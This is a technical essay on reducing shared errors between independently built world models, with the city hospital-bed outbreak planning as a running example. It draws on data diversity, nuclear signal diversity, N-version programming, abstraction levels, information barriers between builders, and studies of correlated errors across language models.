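Splitting the data does let the city measure how much the two estimates disagree. The difference between the two half-sample estimates has variance 4σ²/n, so the square of half the difference on average equals the variance of the combined estimate. The city can therefore estimate roughly how far chance may have thrown its estimate off, even if the model is too complicated for a textbook error formula. The 2026 paper *Model Agreement via Anchoring* cites earlier work in which disagreement between independently trained copies of a machine-learning model accurately estimated their error on new cases of the same type.

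The signal doesn't reveal errors that both halves share. Suppose the records cover only patients who have already gone home. Long stays are then missing, and the mean comes out too short. If μ is the true mean, b the bias and e₁ and e₂ the chance errors, the two estimates are

m₁ = μ + b + e₁ and m₂ = μ + b + e₂

The two estimates differ by e₁ − e₂, because the bias b cancels. If there are 400 records, stays have a standard deviation of 10 days, the true mean is 8 days and the bias is −2 days, the estimates will usually be within a day or two of each other, but both will be centred on 6 days. The number of occupied beds is admissions per day times the mean stay, so the city will plan for a quarter too few beds.

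If the builders' sources have different biases, b₁ and b₂, the expected difference between their estimates is b₁ − b₂. Suppose the second builder gets 200 patients whom a hospital followed until all had gone home. The estimates now differ by 2 days on average, while chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of 1 day. More records would make the gap unmistakable, but they wouldn't show which source is wrong, and the average of the two estimates would still be a day too short.

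### Case counts and hospital admissions

The same thing can happen to the most important number in an outbreak model. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose infected people become infectious at once and stay so for 10 days on average. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the rate r = β − γ, so

R0 = β/γ = 1 + r/γ = 1 + r × (mean infectious period)

If infections grow at 0.10 a day, R0 is 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 2. But a health department counts only the infections its tests detect. If it is expanding testing, so that the detected share grows at 0.03 a day, reported cases grow at 0.13 a day and R0 appears to be 2.3. If laboratories are falling behind and the detected share shrinks at the same rate, R0 appears to be 1.7. The table shows the effect in a city of 100,000 people where, as before, 1 in 100 of those currently infected needs a bed.

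| Share of infections detected | Growth in reported cases, per day | Estimated R0 | Predicted share ever infected | Predicted beds at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 2.0 | 80% | 153 |
| Rising | 0.13 | 2.3 | 86% | 203 |
| Falling | 0.07 | 1.7 | 69% | 100 |

Expanded testing causes false alarms, so the city will reject plans that would have been adequate. Overloaded laboratories are more dangerous, because a plan with 120 beds appears to have ample capacity but would fail.

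Every model fitted to the case counts without allowing for changes in testing will have this error, whatever its formalism. Climate models can similarly share errors because they rely on the same observations. Splitting the counts by district or by alternate days doesn't help if testing is changing everywhere.

Hospital admissions can reveal the error. If a constant share of infected people need hospital care, admissions also grow at 0.10 a day. They lag behind infections, but a constant delay shifts the curve without changing its growth rate. With testing expanding as in the table, the number of reported cases per admission would nearly double in three weeks. The health department would still have to find out why, because the ratio would also rise if the virus were spreading to younger people, who rarely need hospital care. Admissions are also biased, because full hospitals turn patients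 away, so infections appear to grow more slowly once beds run out.

If the city gave both sources to one builder, a careful builder would notice the gap between them and model the change in testing. A less careful one might fit a single growth rate to both sources and get an estimate between the two. With laboratories falling behind, that could mean a growth rate of 0.085, an R0 of 1.85 and a predicted peak of 127 beds, so a plan with 130 beds would pass. With two builders and a joint-acceptance rule, the plan would fail because the model based on admissions would predict a peak of 153 beds. The drawback is that if testing expanded, the city would require 203 beds under the same rule.

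Taking the growth rate from separate sources also doesn't correct a shared error in the infectious period. If the period is really 15 days, R0 is 2.5, and two builders who both took 10 days from the handbook will underestimate R0 however different their records are.

### Pressure and temperature in a reactor

Nuclear engineers traditionally use different measurements for this reason. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007), a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes functional from signal diversity. Two systems have functional diversity if they perform different physical functions, for example if one stops the reaction by inserting control rods and the other by adding boron, which absorbs neutrons. Signal diversity means that different measurements can trigger the protection,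 so one can reveal a problem that another misses. The two often go together, as when one system shuts the reactor down because of high pressure and another because of high temperature.

The report ranks forms of signal diversity by how effective they should be. Outbreak data has rough equivalents:

| Signal diversity, most effective first | In a reactor | In an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantities, different physical effects | Pressure and neutron flux | Hospital admissions and virus in sewage |
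| Different quantities, same physical effect | Pressure and water level, both from pressure sensors | Cases and deaths, both confirmed by the same laboratory test |
| Same quantity, another set of similar sensors | A second set of temperature sensors | Cases counted by a second network of laboratories |

Splitting one dataset would come below even the last row, because both halves come from the same sensors.

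Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that functional diversity was the most common approach in the digital safety systems it surveyed at nuclear plants outside the United States. All three strategies it recommends include functional and signal diversity. The laboratory thinks these kinds of diversity can help even when the requirements are flawed, because each system relies on a different relationship between the measurement and the danger. Different data may therefore be more valuable than a different programming language. A builder who works from sewage data has to model how long people shed the virus, while one who works from hospital admissions has to model who becomes seriously ill.

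However, the report rests on expert judgement and established practice, and it states that nobody can yet quantify how much any form of diversity helps. It also notes that a plant can use only the measurements that are available. This limit is tighter for a city, because a new sensor cannot measure last month's infections.

Different sensors don't make the designs independent either. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, examine a protection system in which one program reads temperature and another reads pressure. They agree that using different inputs is an attractive way to make the designers "intellectually diverse", but show that it doesn't justify multiplying the programs' failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

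Models built from different data sources can still fail together, as can models built by different methods, because their joint error includes the covariance of their difficulty functions. For a model built from admissions and another built from sewage readings, this covariance would be zero if the patterns in the two sources were independent, but both sources record the same outbreak. Suppose 1 outbreak in 10 is unusually fast and produces strange readings in both sources, and each model gets 20 per cent of these outbreaks wrong and 1 per cent of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 2.9 per cent of outbreaks overall, and both are wrong on 0.41 per cent, nearly five times the 0.084 per cent that independence would give. Littlewood and colleagues still consider different inputs good practice, but they think measuring the remaining dependence would be about as hard as measuring the reliability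 of the whole system from scratch.

### Altering the inputs of identical copies

Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, proposed a cheaper approach that needs only one program. They observed that a fault often causes a failure only in special circumstances, and that some programs can receive the same information in many equivalent forms, so a program that fails on one form of the input may succeed on another. In a journal article two years later, they tested two arrangements. A retry block runs the program again on another form of the input if the output fails a check, while N-copy programming runs several copies at once on different forms and compares the results.

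According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, when the programs from the missile-interceptor experiment were retried with a slightly different input, they failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault. The wider the region of possible inputs a fault affects, the harder it is to escape with a small change.

Differences of this kind can also arise by accident. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software that were not exactly in step. The review cites records in which this arrangement survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many depended on a momentary state that only one machine was in. Such differences would probably also help world models written as programs survive crashes and rounding problems. But changing the starting number of infections from 50 to 52 won't help if the model omits waning immunity, because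 that omission affects every plan whose success depends on a second wave.

Altered inputs may be more useful for detecting faults than for tolerating them. *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection* (Knight, Ammann and Santos, 1991) reports that comparing outputs across related inputs could be an effective way to detect faults inserted into several pieces of commercial software. *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues, 2025) generalises the method using metamorphic relations, which are known rules that connect the outputs for different inputs. With these rules, programs can be given different inputs, or even different functions to compute, and their results can still be checked against each other. The evaluation estimates how much more an attacker would have to spend to defeat the system, so it doesn't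 show how many accidental shared failures the method would prevent.

Such rules are attractive for world models because modelers can apply them without knowing the right answer. In the SEIR equations, for example, doubling the population and the number of people in every compartment must double the predicted number of infections. A program that breaks this rule has a fault, though following it doesn't guarantee that the program's R0 is correct.

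Gorbett and colleagues measured how many shared errors a consistency check misses when two language models judge the same claims. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that the check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true opposite, so the models did not both contradict themselves.

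### What AI builders already know

Language models have already learned from a lot of text before they receive a city's records. Much of that text is probably common to them all, as the evidence on shared errors suggests. Nobody appears to have given AI builders different data sources and compared the errors of the world models they wrote, but the shared text is likely to matter most early in an outbreak, because records are scarce then.

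Suppose two AI builders both initially believe that patients stay in hospital for 5 days, and each gives this belief as much weight as 20 observed patients. The true mean is 8 days. If each builder then sees a separate sample of 20 patients, its estimate is on average (20 × 8 + 20 × 5)/40 = 6.5 days. Both estimates are about 1.5 days too short, even though the samples don't overlap. With 200 patients each, the shared error falls to about 0.3 days.

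*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a 2026 study, used language models' estimates of how strongly various factors affect an outcome as the starting point for statistical analyses of small samples. Across 34 such effects, the errors of three models from Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. This was partly because the models all confused a factor's effect on its own with its effect when the other factors were held constant. Removing the part of the errors due to this confusion lowered the correlation on real datasets where the factors overlapped, but not in a randomised test.

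Errors in rough numerical estimates show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small language models and found an average correlation of about 0.65 between their errors, using outlier-resistant measures. Shared training text could explain this, but so could the choice of questions or mistakes in the answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this applies to people too.

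Experiments that separate the training data are rarer. *From Plato to Aristotle*, published in 2026, trained pairs of image-recognition networks on samples of 25,000 images that had only about 0.5 per cent in common. In an exploratory comparison, these pairs differed more on average, on every measure, than pairs that shared a training set. This doesn't establish that networks trained on separate data made fewer of the same mistakes.

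Dividing the data also leaves each model with less to learn from, and the loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in independence. Suppose, for illustration, that two models trained on the same data are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.35. They are then both wrong at once 9.6 per cent of the time. If separate data lowers the correlation to 0.30 but raises each error rate to 22 per cent, they are both wrong at once 10 per cent of the time.

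Varying only the randomness of later training doesn't seem to add much diversity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, another 2026 study, trained two copies of one base model to judge answers, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

When two builders each write a world model, it may help if one of them relies less on prior knowledge. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared language models that sorted documents into categories. Large generative models tended to misclassify the same documents. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that researchers train on labelled examples for each task, made different mistakes, apparently because it drew its category boundaries more from those examples than from prior knowledge. By analogy,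 a city might gain more by pairing an AI-written outbreak model with one that a statistician fits to local records than with one that a second AI builds from different records.

If both builders must be AI systems, the city can at least ask each to take its numbers from the records it receives and to mark any number it had to supply itself. If both mark the infectious period, they probably took it from the same literature, and the city knows to pay for measuring it next.

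## Assigning different levels of abstraction

A builder who has only citywide admissions data will probably model the city as a whole, while one who has household surveys and ward records can model individual people. A manager can also create this difference by asking one builder for a coarse model and another for a detailed one. Coarse models tend to go wrong because they average over differences that matter, and detailed models because they need many numbers that nobody knows well. A coarse model and a detailed one might therefore share fewer errors than two models at the same level.

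### What averaging hides

The outbreak model so far gives everyone the same number of contacts. With R0 at 2, it predicts that about 80 per cent of the city will catch the disease. Suppose instead that half the residents have 0.5 times the average contact rate and the other half 1.5 times, and that people meet each other in proportion to their contacts. Three quarters of everyone's contacts are then with the high-contact half, so three quarters of early cases are high-contact people. R0 is still 2 if, while nobody is immune, a low-contact person infects 0.8 others on average and a high-contact person 2.4:

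R0 = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 2

Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, give the final-size equations for a population with several groups. If zL and zH are the shares of the low-contact and high-contact halves that eventually catch the disease, the equations become

zL = 1 − e^(−(0.2 zL + 0.6 zH))

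zH = 1 − e^(−(0.6 zL + 1.8 zH))

Each exponent is the average number of infectious contacts a group member receives over the whole outbreak, and e raised to minus that number is the chance of receiving none. The solution is zL ≈ 0.44 and zH ≈ 0.83, so about 63 per cent of the city catches the disease. This is below 80 per cent because high-contact people catch the disease early and become immune, and those still susceptible have fewer contacts.

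The direction of the error depends on where the coarse model's R0 came from. The table assumes, as before, a city of 100,000 people where 1 in 100 of those currently infected needs a bed.

| City | People an average resident would infect | R0 | Share ever infected | Beds at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 2 | 2 | 80% | 153 |
| Two groups, same R0 | 1.6 | 2 | 63% | 118 |
| Two groups, same average contacts | 2 | 2.5 | 74% | 182 |

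A builder who estimates R0 from the early growth of the outbreak gets the right R0, but the uniform model then predicts 153 beds when the city needs 118, which causes false alarms. A builder who estimates R0 from a survey of average contacts also predicts 153 beds, but in this case the city needs 182, so a plan with 160 beds would pass the model's test and still leave the city short. The survey gives too low an R0 because the people who spread the disease early have more contacts than the average resident. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) shows that, for two types of people and a fixed average contact rate, R0 is always higher when the types differ.

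Some kinds of averaging bias a model in a known direction. Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*, consider people who differ only in how easily they catch the disease. Someone with susceptibility λ avoids infection after a total exposure a with probability e^(−aλ). If half the city has susceptibility 0.5 and half 1.5, an exposure of 1 leaves an average of 41 per cent uninfected, compared with 37 per cent if everyone has susceptibility 1. They prove that, for a fixed mean, variation in susceptibility always makes the outbreak smaller. But *Heterogeneity can markedly increase final outbreak size in the SIR model* (2023) finds that uneven contacts in a network can make it larger, depending on R0. A city therefore can't assume that its coarse model overestimates the outbreak.

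### What detail costs

The two-group model needs a second contact rate and a rule for who meets whom. A model of every household and ward needs far more inputs. If a prediction is the product of four independent inputs, each with a typical error of 10 per cent, its typical error is about 20 per cent. With 16 such inputs it is about 40 per cent. Errors partly cancel if the model instead adds up separate estimates for many wards, but not if every estimate uses the same wrong length of stay. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) describes the general tendency. The effective dimension is roughly the number of inputs that influence the result, alone or in combination.

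In *MEmilio*, Bicker, Gerstein and colleagues (2026) present software for epidemic models at several levels of detail. They fitted one type of model to German intensive-care data, both for the whole country and for 400 districts. The national model had narrower uncertainty only because it assumed the same infection rate everywhere. They argue that the wider district ranges reflect real local differences, so the national model's precision may be partly false. But wide ranges for bed demand will cause many safe plans to be rejected if the specification allows only a 1 per cent risk of a shortage.

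### Sound abstraction

A coarse model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if it covers everything the detailed model can do. Suppose the detailed model follows every patient, while the coarse one records only whether the hospital has 0–50, 51–100, 101–150 or more than 150 occupied beds. If the detailed model can go from 95 beds to 104 overnight, the coarse model must allow a move from the 51–100 band to the 101–150 band. Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as

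f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Here f is one step of the detailed model, g is one step of the coarse model, and a translates a detailed state into the coarse states that describe it. The formula reads from left to right, so the left side is a detailed step followed by translation, and the right side is translation followed by a coarse step. The sign ⪯ means that the outcomes on the right must include all those on the left. For probabilistic models, this applies to probability distributions over outcomes.

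If a sound coarse model never reaches a shortage, the detailed model never does either. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) states that if the original system has a counterexample, the abstraction must have one too. This is useful because a verifier can often check a small model exhaustively when the detailed one is too large to check that way.

However, a failure in the abstraction may have no equivalent in the original, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes. The banded model, for instance, treats 55 and 95 occupied beds as the same state. Starting from 55, it therefore allows a move to the 101–150 band on the first night and to more than 150 on the second, although no detailed run could add 96 patients in two days. Narrower bands reduce such false alarms but take more computing. *An Information Theory of Finite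 Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) points out that an abstraction with a single state allows every possible behaviour, so it can't be used to prove anything safe.

Soundness lets us test a coarse model against a detailed one. If a plan passes in the coarse model but fails in the detailed one, either the coarse model isn't a sound abstraction or one of the programs has a fault. The uniform outbreak model fails this test because it passes the plan with 160 beds, while the two-group model with the same average contacts predicts demand for 182. To be sound, the uniform model would have to predict a range of demand that includes 182 beds. If a plan fails only in the coarse model, the cause may just be the missing detail.

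The test compares the two models only with each other, not with the city. If the detailed model has no path from recovered back to susceptible, it produces no second wave, and a coarse model can also omit the second wave and still be a sound abstraction. Requiring both models to accept a plan wouldn't help, because the detailed model accepts every plan that a sound coarse model accepts. The coarse model might reject some plans that the detailed model wrongly accepts, but the definition doesn't ensure this.

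The builders of two models at different levels of abstraction have to derive them separately if each model is to serve as a check on the other. One builder could fit a citywide model to hospital admissions while another builds a detailed model from household surveys and ward records, without either seeing the other's model. The city can then add up the infections in the detailed model and compare the total with the citywide model's prediction. If the two differ by more than their stated uncertainty, at least one model probably contains an error that its builder missed.

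### Agents against equations

There is a controlled comparison of two levels of abstraction for scientific models, but not for AI-written ones. In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007) compared SEIR equations with an agent-based model, which follows each person and their contacts. They tested five contact networks, each with equal and with varying contact rates, and ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times with 200 people and an R0 of about 4.1. The average contact rates and other parameters matched those in the equations, so any difference in results had to come from the network, the variation between people or chance. The table shows the averages for the runs with varying contact rates.

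| Model | Days to the peak | Ill at the peak | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 48 | 27% | 98% |
| Agents, everyone can meet everyone | 45 | 27% | 90% |
| Agents, random links | 50 | 25% | 86% |
| Agents, a few people with very many links | 44 | 24% | 80% |
| Agents, mostly local links and a few long ones | 84 | 17% | 83% |
| Agents, only near neighbours on a ring | 75 | 9% | 51% |

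Rahmandad and Sterman counted the models as agreeing on a measure if the equations' result lay within the range that covered 95 per cent of the agent-based runs. By this standard, the models agreed on the time of the peak in all ten conditions, and on its height except in the two networks with mostly or only local links. They agreed on the share ever infected in only three conditions, all with identical contact rates.

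This standard is lenient. On the ring with identical contact rates, an average of 65 per cent of people became infected in the agent model and 98 per cent in the equation model, but the models counted as agreeing because the runs varied so much. A hospital also has to prepare for outbreaks worse than the average. When a few people had very many links and contact rates varied, the 95 per cent range for the peak went up to 31.5 per cent of the population. If the range left out equal numbers of runs at each end, about 1 run in 40 had an even higher peak, which is more than a 1 per cent limit allows.

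The equations matched the agent-based model far more closely when Rahmandad and Sterman fitted them to the cumulative cases from 2,000 of its runs, treating each run as if it were a real outbreak. The median R² (the share of variation that the fit accounts for) was at least 0.985 in every condition. But the fitted R0 had to compensate for the network that the equations leave out. With varying contact rates, its median fell to 2.3 for the network with a few highly connected people and 1.35 for the ring, although the agents' parameters implied about 4.1. A good match between a coarse model and the detailed model it was fitted to is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

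Models that agree about an outbreak can also disagree about a plan to control it. In the network with a few highly connected people, varying the contact rates reduced the average share ever infected from 92 to 80 per cent when nobody intervened. When contacts fell sharply as cases rose, the same variation increased the share from 15 to 25 per cent, because people with many contacts tended to catch and spread the disease before the restrictions took effect. A comparison between levels should therefore include the plans the city is considering.

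The more recent comparison by Bicker and colleagues helps show which details matter. They ran an agent-based model and three kinds of aggregate equations from the same starting data. When every stage of the disease had an exponentially distributed duration and people mixed in one large home, one large school, one large workplace and so on, all four models gave almost identical results. With more realistic durations, the agent-based model produced higher and sharper peaks. The two more flexible kinds of equations came closer to it than the ordinary ones, but their peaks in newly infected people were still 25 per cent too low. Two of the three aggregate models put the peak in intensive care about 20 days late, which would be a serious error in a weekly staffing plan.

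Replacing the large locations with many small ones, by contrast, substantially reduced infections, intensive-care admissions and deaths in the agent-based model, but the aggregate models didn't capture this. A coarse model could therefore miss a hazard because of one simplification and raise a false alarm because of another, or the two errors could cancel out and go unnoticed. Because the study used simulations as its reference, it doesn't show how often models at either level would have been wrong about a real outbreak.

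### Cheap models that should agree

Engineers already use models at several levels together in multi-fidelity modelling, but they do it to save computation rather than to make the models diverse. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes how a fast model handles most of the evaluations while a slow, trusted model keeps the result accurate. Engineers often derive the fast model from the slow one by simplifying its physics, reducing its equations or fitting a curve to its outputs.

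In one common method, the engineer runs both models on a few cases and the cheap model on many more. The extra runs show whether the few cases were unusual, and the engineer corrects the expensive model's average accordingly. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give a formula for the gain. With one cheap model, whose cost is a fraction c of the expensive model's and whose outputs have correlation ρ with it, the mean squared error for a fixed budget shrinks by the factor

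(√(1 − ρ²) + √(cρ²))²

If the faster model needs a thousandth of the compute, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' outputs leaves 78 per cent of the error, 0.9 leaves 22 per cent and 0.99 leaves 3 per cent. The faster model can be systematically wrong and still be useful, as long as its output rises and falls with that of the slower one. For estimating the probability of a failure, its usefulness depends on how consistently the two models class the same cases as safe or failed.

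The "error" in this formula is the low-compute model's distance from the high-compute model's answer, not from the truth. If the high-compute model misses the second wave, the ideal low-compute model under this formula misses it too. To check its predictions, the city wants models that are wrong about different cases.

High correlation between outputs isn't bad in itself, because two accurate models will both follow the real outbreak. Suppose peak demand varies between outbreaks with a standard deviation of 30 beds, and two separately built models each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 beds. Their predictions have a correlation of 30²/(30² + 10²) = 0.9, but their errors have a correlation of zero. A copy of one model that takes less compute to run might have a correlation of 0.99 with the original, because it reproduces the original's errors as well. Multi-fidelity modelling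 would favour the copy, although it is nearly useless as a check on the original.

Modelers could still use one technique from this field with a separately built fast model. Engineers use fast models to find the rare cases in which a system is likely to fail, and then run the slow model on those cases. A city could run its coarse outbreak model on thousands of combinations of R0, length of hospital stay and staff absence, and then run the detailed model on the ones that look most dangerous. This wouldn't reveal a risk that both models omit, but it might expose a fault in the detailed model that ordinary test cases would rarely reach.

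### What else changes with the level

Assigning builders different levels of abstraction also changes their formalism and data, so a coarse and a detailed model may disagree for reasons other than the level of detail. A builder who follows individuals will usually write a simulation with random events and need data on households, workplaces and travel, while a builder who models the whole city can use differential equations and a single series of case counts. Even in Rahmandad and Sterman's comparison of differential equations with agents, part of the gap comes from chance, which a Markov chain with the same four compartments would also have shown.

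A dispute over smallpox vaccination illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether models disagree because of their levels of abstraction or their inputs. In 2002, Kaplan, Craft and Wein used differential equations to study an attack on a large city and recommended vaccinating everyone. Halloran and colleagues used an agent-based model and preferred to trace and vaccinate the contacts of infected people. Halloran's group attributed the disagreement to the equations' assumption that everyone is alike and mixes evenly. But when Kaplan and Wein ran the equations with Halloran's parameters, including a population of 2,000 instead of 10 million, they closely reproduced the agent-based results. They concluded that the inputs explained the different recommendations.

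A detailed model can also omit something important that a coarser one includes. Rahmandad and Sterman point out that a builder with limited time may represent every person but treat their behaviour as fixed, while a coarser model can include people staying at home as cases rise. In their experiments, this change in behaviour affected the average outcome much more than switching from equations to agents did. AI builders may be less limited by time, but they still need data on how people respond.

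Anyone deciding whether to vary the abstraction level, the formalism or the data next time needs to know which of them reduced shared errors, though a city that only wants fewer such errors does not. Researchers could find out by asking AI builders for four kinds of outbreak model based on the same records: a uniform and a two-group population, each as differential equations and as a Markov chain. Comparing the uniform and two-group models within each formalism would isolate the effect of detail, and repeating this with different records would show how much the data adds.

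## Information barriers between builders

If one builder of an epidemic model reads another's draft and copies its assumption of permanent immunity, both models can miss a second wave, and differences in formalism, data or detail won't reveal the error. An information barrier is meant to prevent such copying, but it also closes channels through which builders learn about their mistakes.

### How an error reaches several builders

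| Channel | What a barrier removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between builders | Assumptions that one copies from another | Mistakes that both would make alone |
| Common specification | One author's omissions, if separate authors write two specifications | Anything the city told both authors wrongly |
| Clarifications sent to everyone | A wrong answer that misleads every builder | The original gap, for every builder who didn't ask |
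| Shared software libraries | A library fault that affects every model | Weaknesses of a standard method that all the libraries use |
| Shared test cases | Faults that survive in every model because one test set misses them | Faults that no available record would reveal |
| Common reviewer | One person's blind spots, and ideas the reviewer carries from one model to another | Beliefs that all the available reviewers hold |
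| Shared context, memory or files, for AI agents | Anything one agent wrote that another would imitate | Habits the agents learned from the same training text |

Keeping the builders apart addresses only the errors in the first and last rows. The errors in the other rows come from someone or something that all the builders depend on, so they can reach builders who have never heard of each other.

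### Avizienis's rules for separate teams

The most detailed rules come from N-version programming. Avizienis calls a channel of this kind a "fault leak" link, and his examples include casual conversations, emails, flaws in a shared manual and a faulty compiler that several teams use. His rules forbid the programming teams from communicating directly. A coordinating team prepares the final specification and the test data. It also collects the teams' questions, consults experts where necessary, and answers either the team that asked or all of them.

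Every message must be in a standard written form, and the coordinators keep copies. If two programs later turn out to have related faults, someone can search the messages for the cause. If they find a previously unknown leak, the coordinators add a rule against it.

The specification should describe what the program must do but not how. For a staffing plan, the coordinators would define the acceptable risk of a bed shortage but not the health states in the model. Avizienis calls the specification the "hard core" of the approach because its flaws can affect every team's work.

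These rules give the coordinating team a lot of influence, because it supplies the specification, answers every question, reviews the work and runs the acceptance tests. If its members wrongly believe that immunity is permanent, they will pass this belief on to every builder, and a model in which immunity wanes might fail the acceptance test. The stored messages would help trace the mistake, but only after something else had revealed it.

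### Boeing's objection

Boeing rejected diverse software for the 777, arguing that isolating the teams would impede communication and make the system less dependable, according to *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013). Programmers who can talk freely to the engineers are more likely to discover that a requirement is wrong.

The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that Boeing initially had three teams at GEC-Avionics write separate programs for the three primary flight computers, which calculate how the panels on the wings and tail should move. According to an unnamed source, the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification. Their questions slowed the work until Boeing had one team write a single program for all three computers. This account is compatible with the previous one, but it suggests that the schedule also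 influenced the decision.

Pilgrim, posting to a newsgroup from a BAE Systems address, recalled that the software was originally going to be in C, Ada and PLM, but that the developers later used a subset of Ada on three different targets. Using different processors and compilers can still protect against a fault in any one of them, but a vote between the three computers wouldn't catch a mistake in the program they share.

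A fault in early test flights supports Boeing's point about communication. The flight computers shut down all rudder control because the rudder seemed to have moved about two degrees further than they had commanded. A source told The Seattle Times that the programmers hadn't anticipated how much the tail bends when the rudder moves. Three isolated teams working from the same specification might all have missed this, but an engineer who knew the tail could have told them about it.

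However, the programmers could have consulted that engineer without talking to a rival software team. Salako and Strigini object that Boeing's argument allows only complete isolation or no diversity, when a manager can restrict some communication channels and leave others open. The question is also unsettled in aviation, where, according to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency advocates dissimilar software from several independent teams.

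### What changes when builders are not fully isolated

The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller assume that each version is sampled independently. Salako and Strigini work out what happens without this assumption.

They consider common influences, which are things that vary unpredictably and affect both builders. A handbook that every builder is certain to use doesn't count, because its mistakes are already part of the method and therefore of the difficulty functions. But if a manager picks one of two handbooks at random and gives it to both builders, their errors are linked even on a single case. If A gets the case wrong, the manager probably picked the worse handbook, so B is more likely to be wrong too. The joint error then has an extra term:

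P(both wrong) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[C(X)]

The first two terms come from Littlewood and Miller. C(x) is the covariance between the two builders' error probabilities on case x as the common influences vary, and E[C(X)] is its average over the cases.

To see how large this term can be, suppose builders with one handbook miss the waning-immunity hazard 2 per cent of the time, and builders with the other miss it 34 per cent. The manager doesn't know which handbook is better and can assign the two handbooks in three ways.

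| Assignment | Each builder misses the hazard | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides which handbook both builders get | 18% | 5.8% |
| A separate toss for each builder | 18% | 3.2% |
| One handbook each, with a toss to decide who gets which | 18% | 0.7% |

Salako and Strigini's first theorem applies to the step from the first row to the second. If two builders use the same method, replacing a common influence with a separate random draw for each builder never increases the expected joint error. When the methods are identical, the covariance is a variance, as in Eckhardt and Lee's result.

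The second theorem extends this to builders with different methods, provided the influence never makes a case harder for one builder while making it easier for the other. The exact condition is that the covariance is not negative for any case, whatever values the other common influences take. A deadline usually meets this condition, because less time makes both builders more likely to be wrong about everything. If the influence instead helps one builder whenever it hinders the other, removing the link makes things worse, as in going from the third row back to the second. Salako and Strigini suggest that managers could create such links deliberately, for instance by letting two teams choose any algorithms they like as long as the choices differ.

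According to their third theorem, common influences don't undo the advantage of mixing methods. If two builders using method A have the same joint error as two using method B, a mixed pair is at least as good as either matched pair. So a city that can't keep its builders fully apart still has a reason to give them different methods.

The first two theorems compare only arrangements in which each builder's own error rate stays the same. This is a severe restriction, because most useful information changes that rate. If the manager in the example found out which handbook was better and gave it to both builders, both would miss the hazard only 0.04 per cent of the time, far less than under any of the three random assignments. Salako and Strigini have no general theorem about whether builders should talk to each other or send questions to the manager. The answer depends on how much each builder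 learns and how much more alike their remaining mistakes become.

### A clarification that increases correlation and improves safety

Two isolated builders each miss 10 per cent of hazards, and both miss the same hazard 2 per cent of the time. So when one misses a hazard, the other misses it too 20 per cent of the time. Now the coordinator sends both of them a clarification. Each builder's own rate falls to 4 per cent, but when one misses a hazard, the other now does so 40 per cent of the time. The joint rate is

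0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016

or 1.6 per cent. By the measure φ, the correlation between the builders' errors has risen from 0.11 to 0.38. Joint errors used to be twice as frequent as independence would predict, and now they are ten times as frequent. But the city misses a fifth fewer hazards than before. A manager who judged the clarification by its effect on correlation would have withheld it.

The benefit could be larger for false alarms. If the same percentages applied to safe plans, isolated builders would block 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 per cent of them under a joint-acceptance rule, and 4 + 4 − 1.6 = 6.4 per cent after the clarification.

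The result depends on how similar the remaining errors are. If the second builder were also wrong in half the cases where the first was wrong, the joint rate would be back at 2 per cent. At 60 per cent of those cases, it would be 2.4 per cent, and isolation would have been safer. In general, a clarification reduces missed hazards if it cuts each builder's error rate by a larger factor than it raises the chance that, when one builder is wrong, the other is too.

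The coordinator can also be mistaken. Suppose a tenth of all hazards involve waning immunity, and a wrong answer would make both builders miss all of them. Both builders would then miss about 11.4 per cent of all hazards. If the coordinator has more than about a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, the builders are safer without the answer. Asking a second expert before replying to everyone would therefore be worth a short delay.

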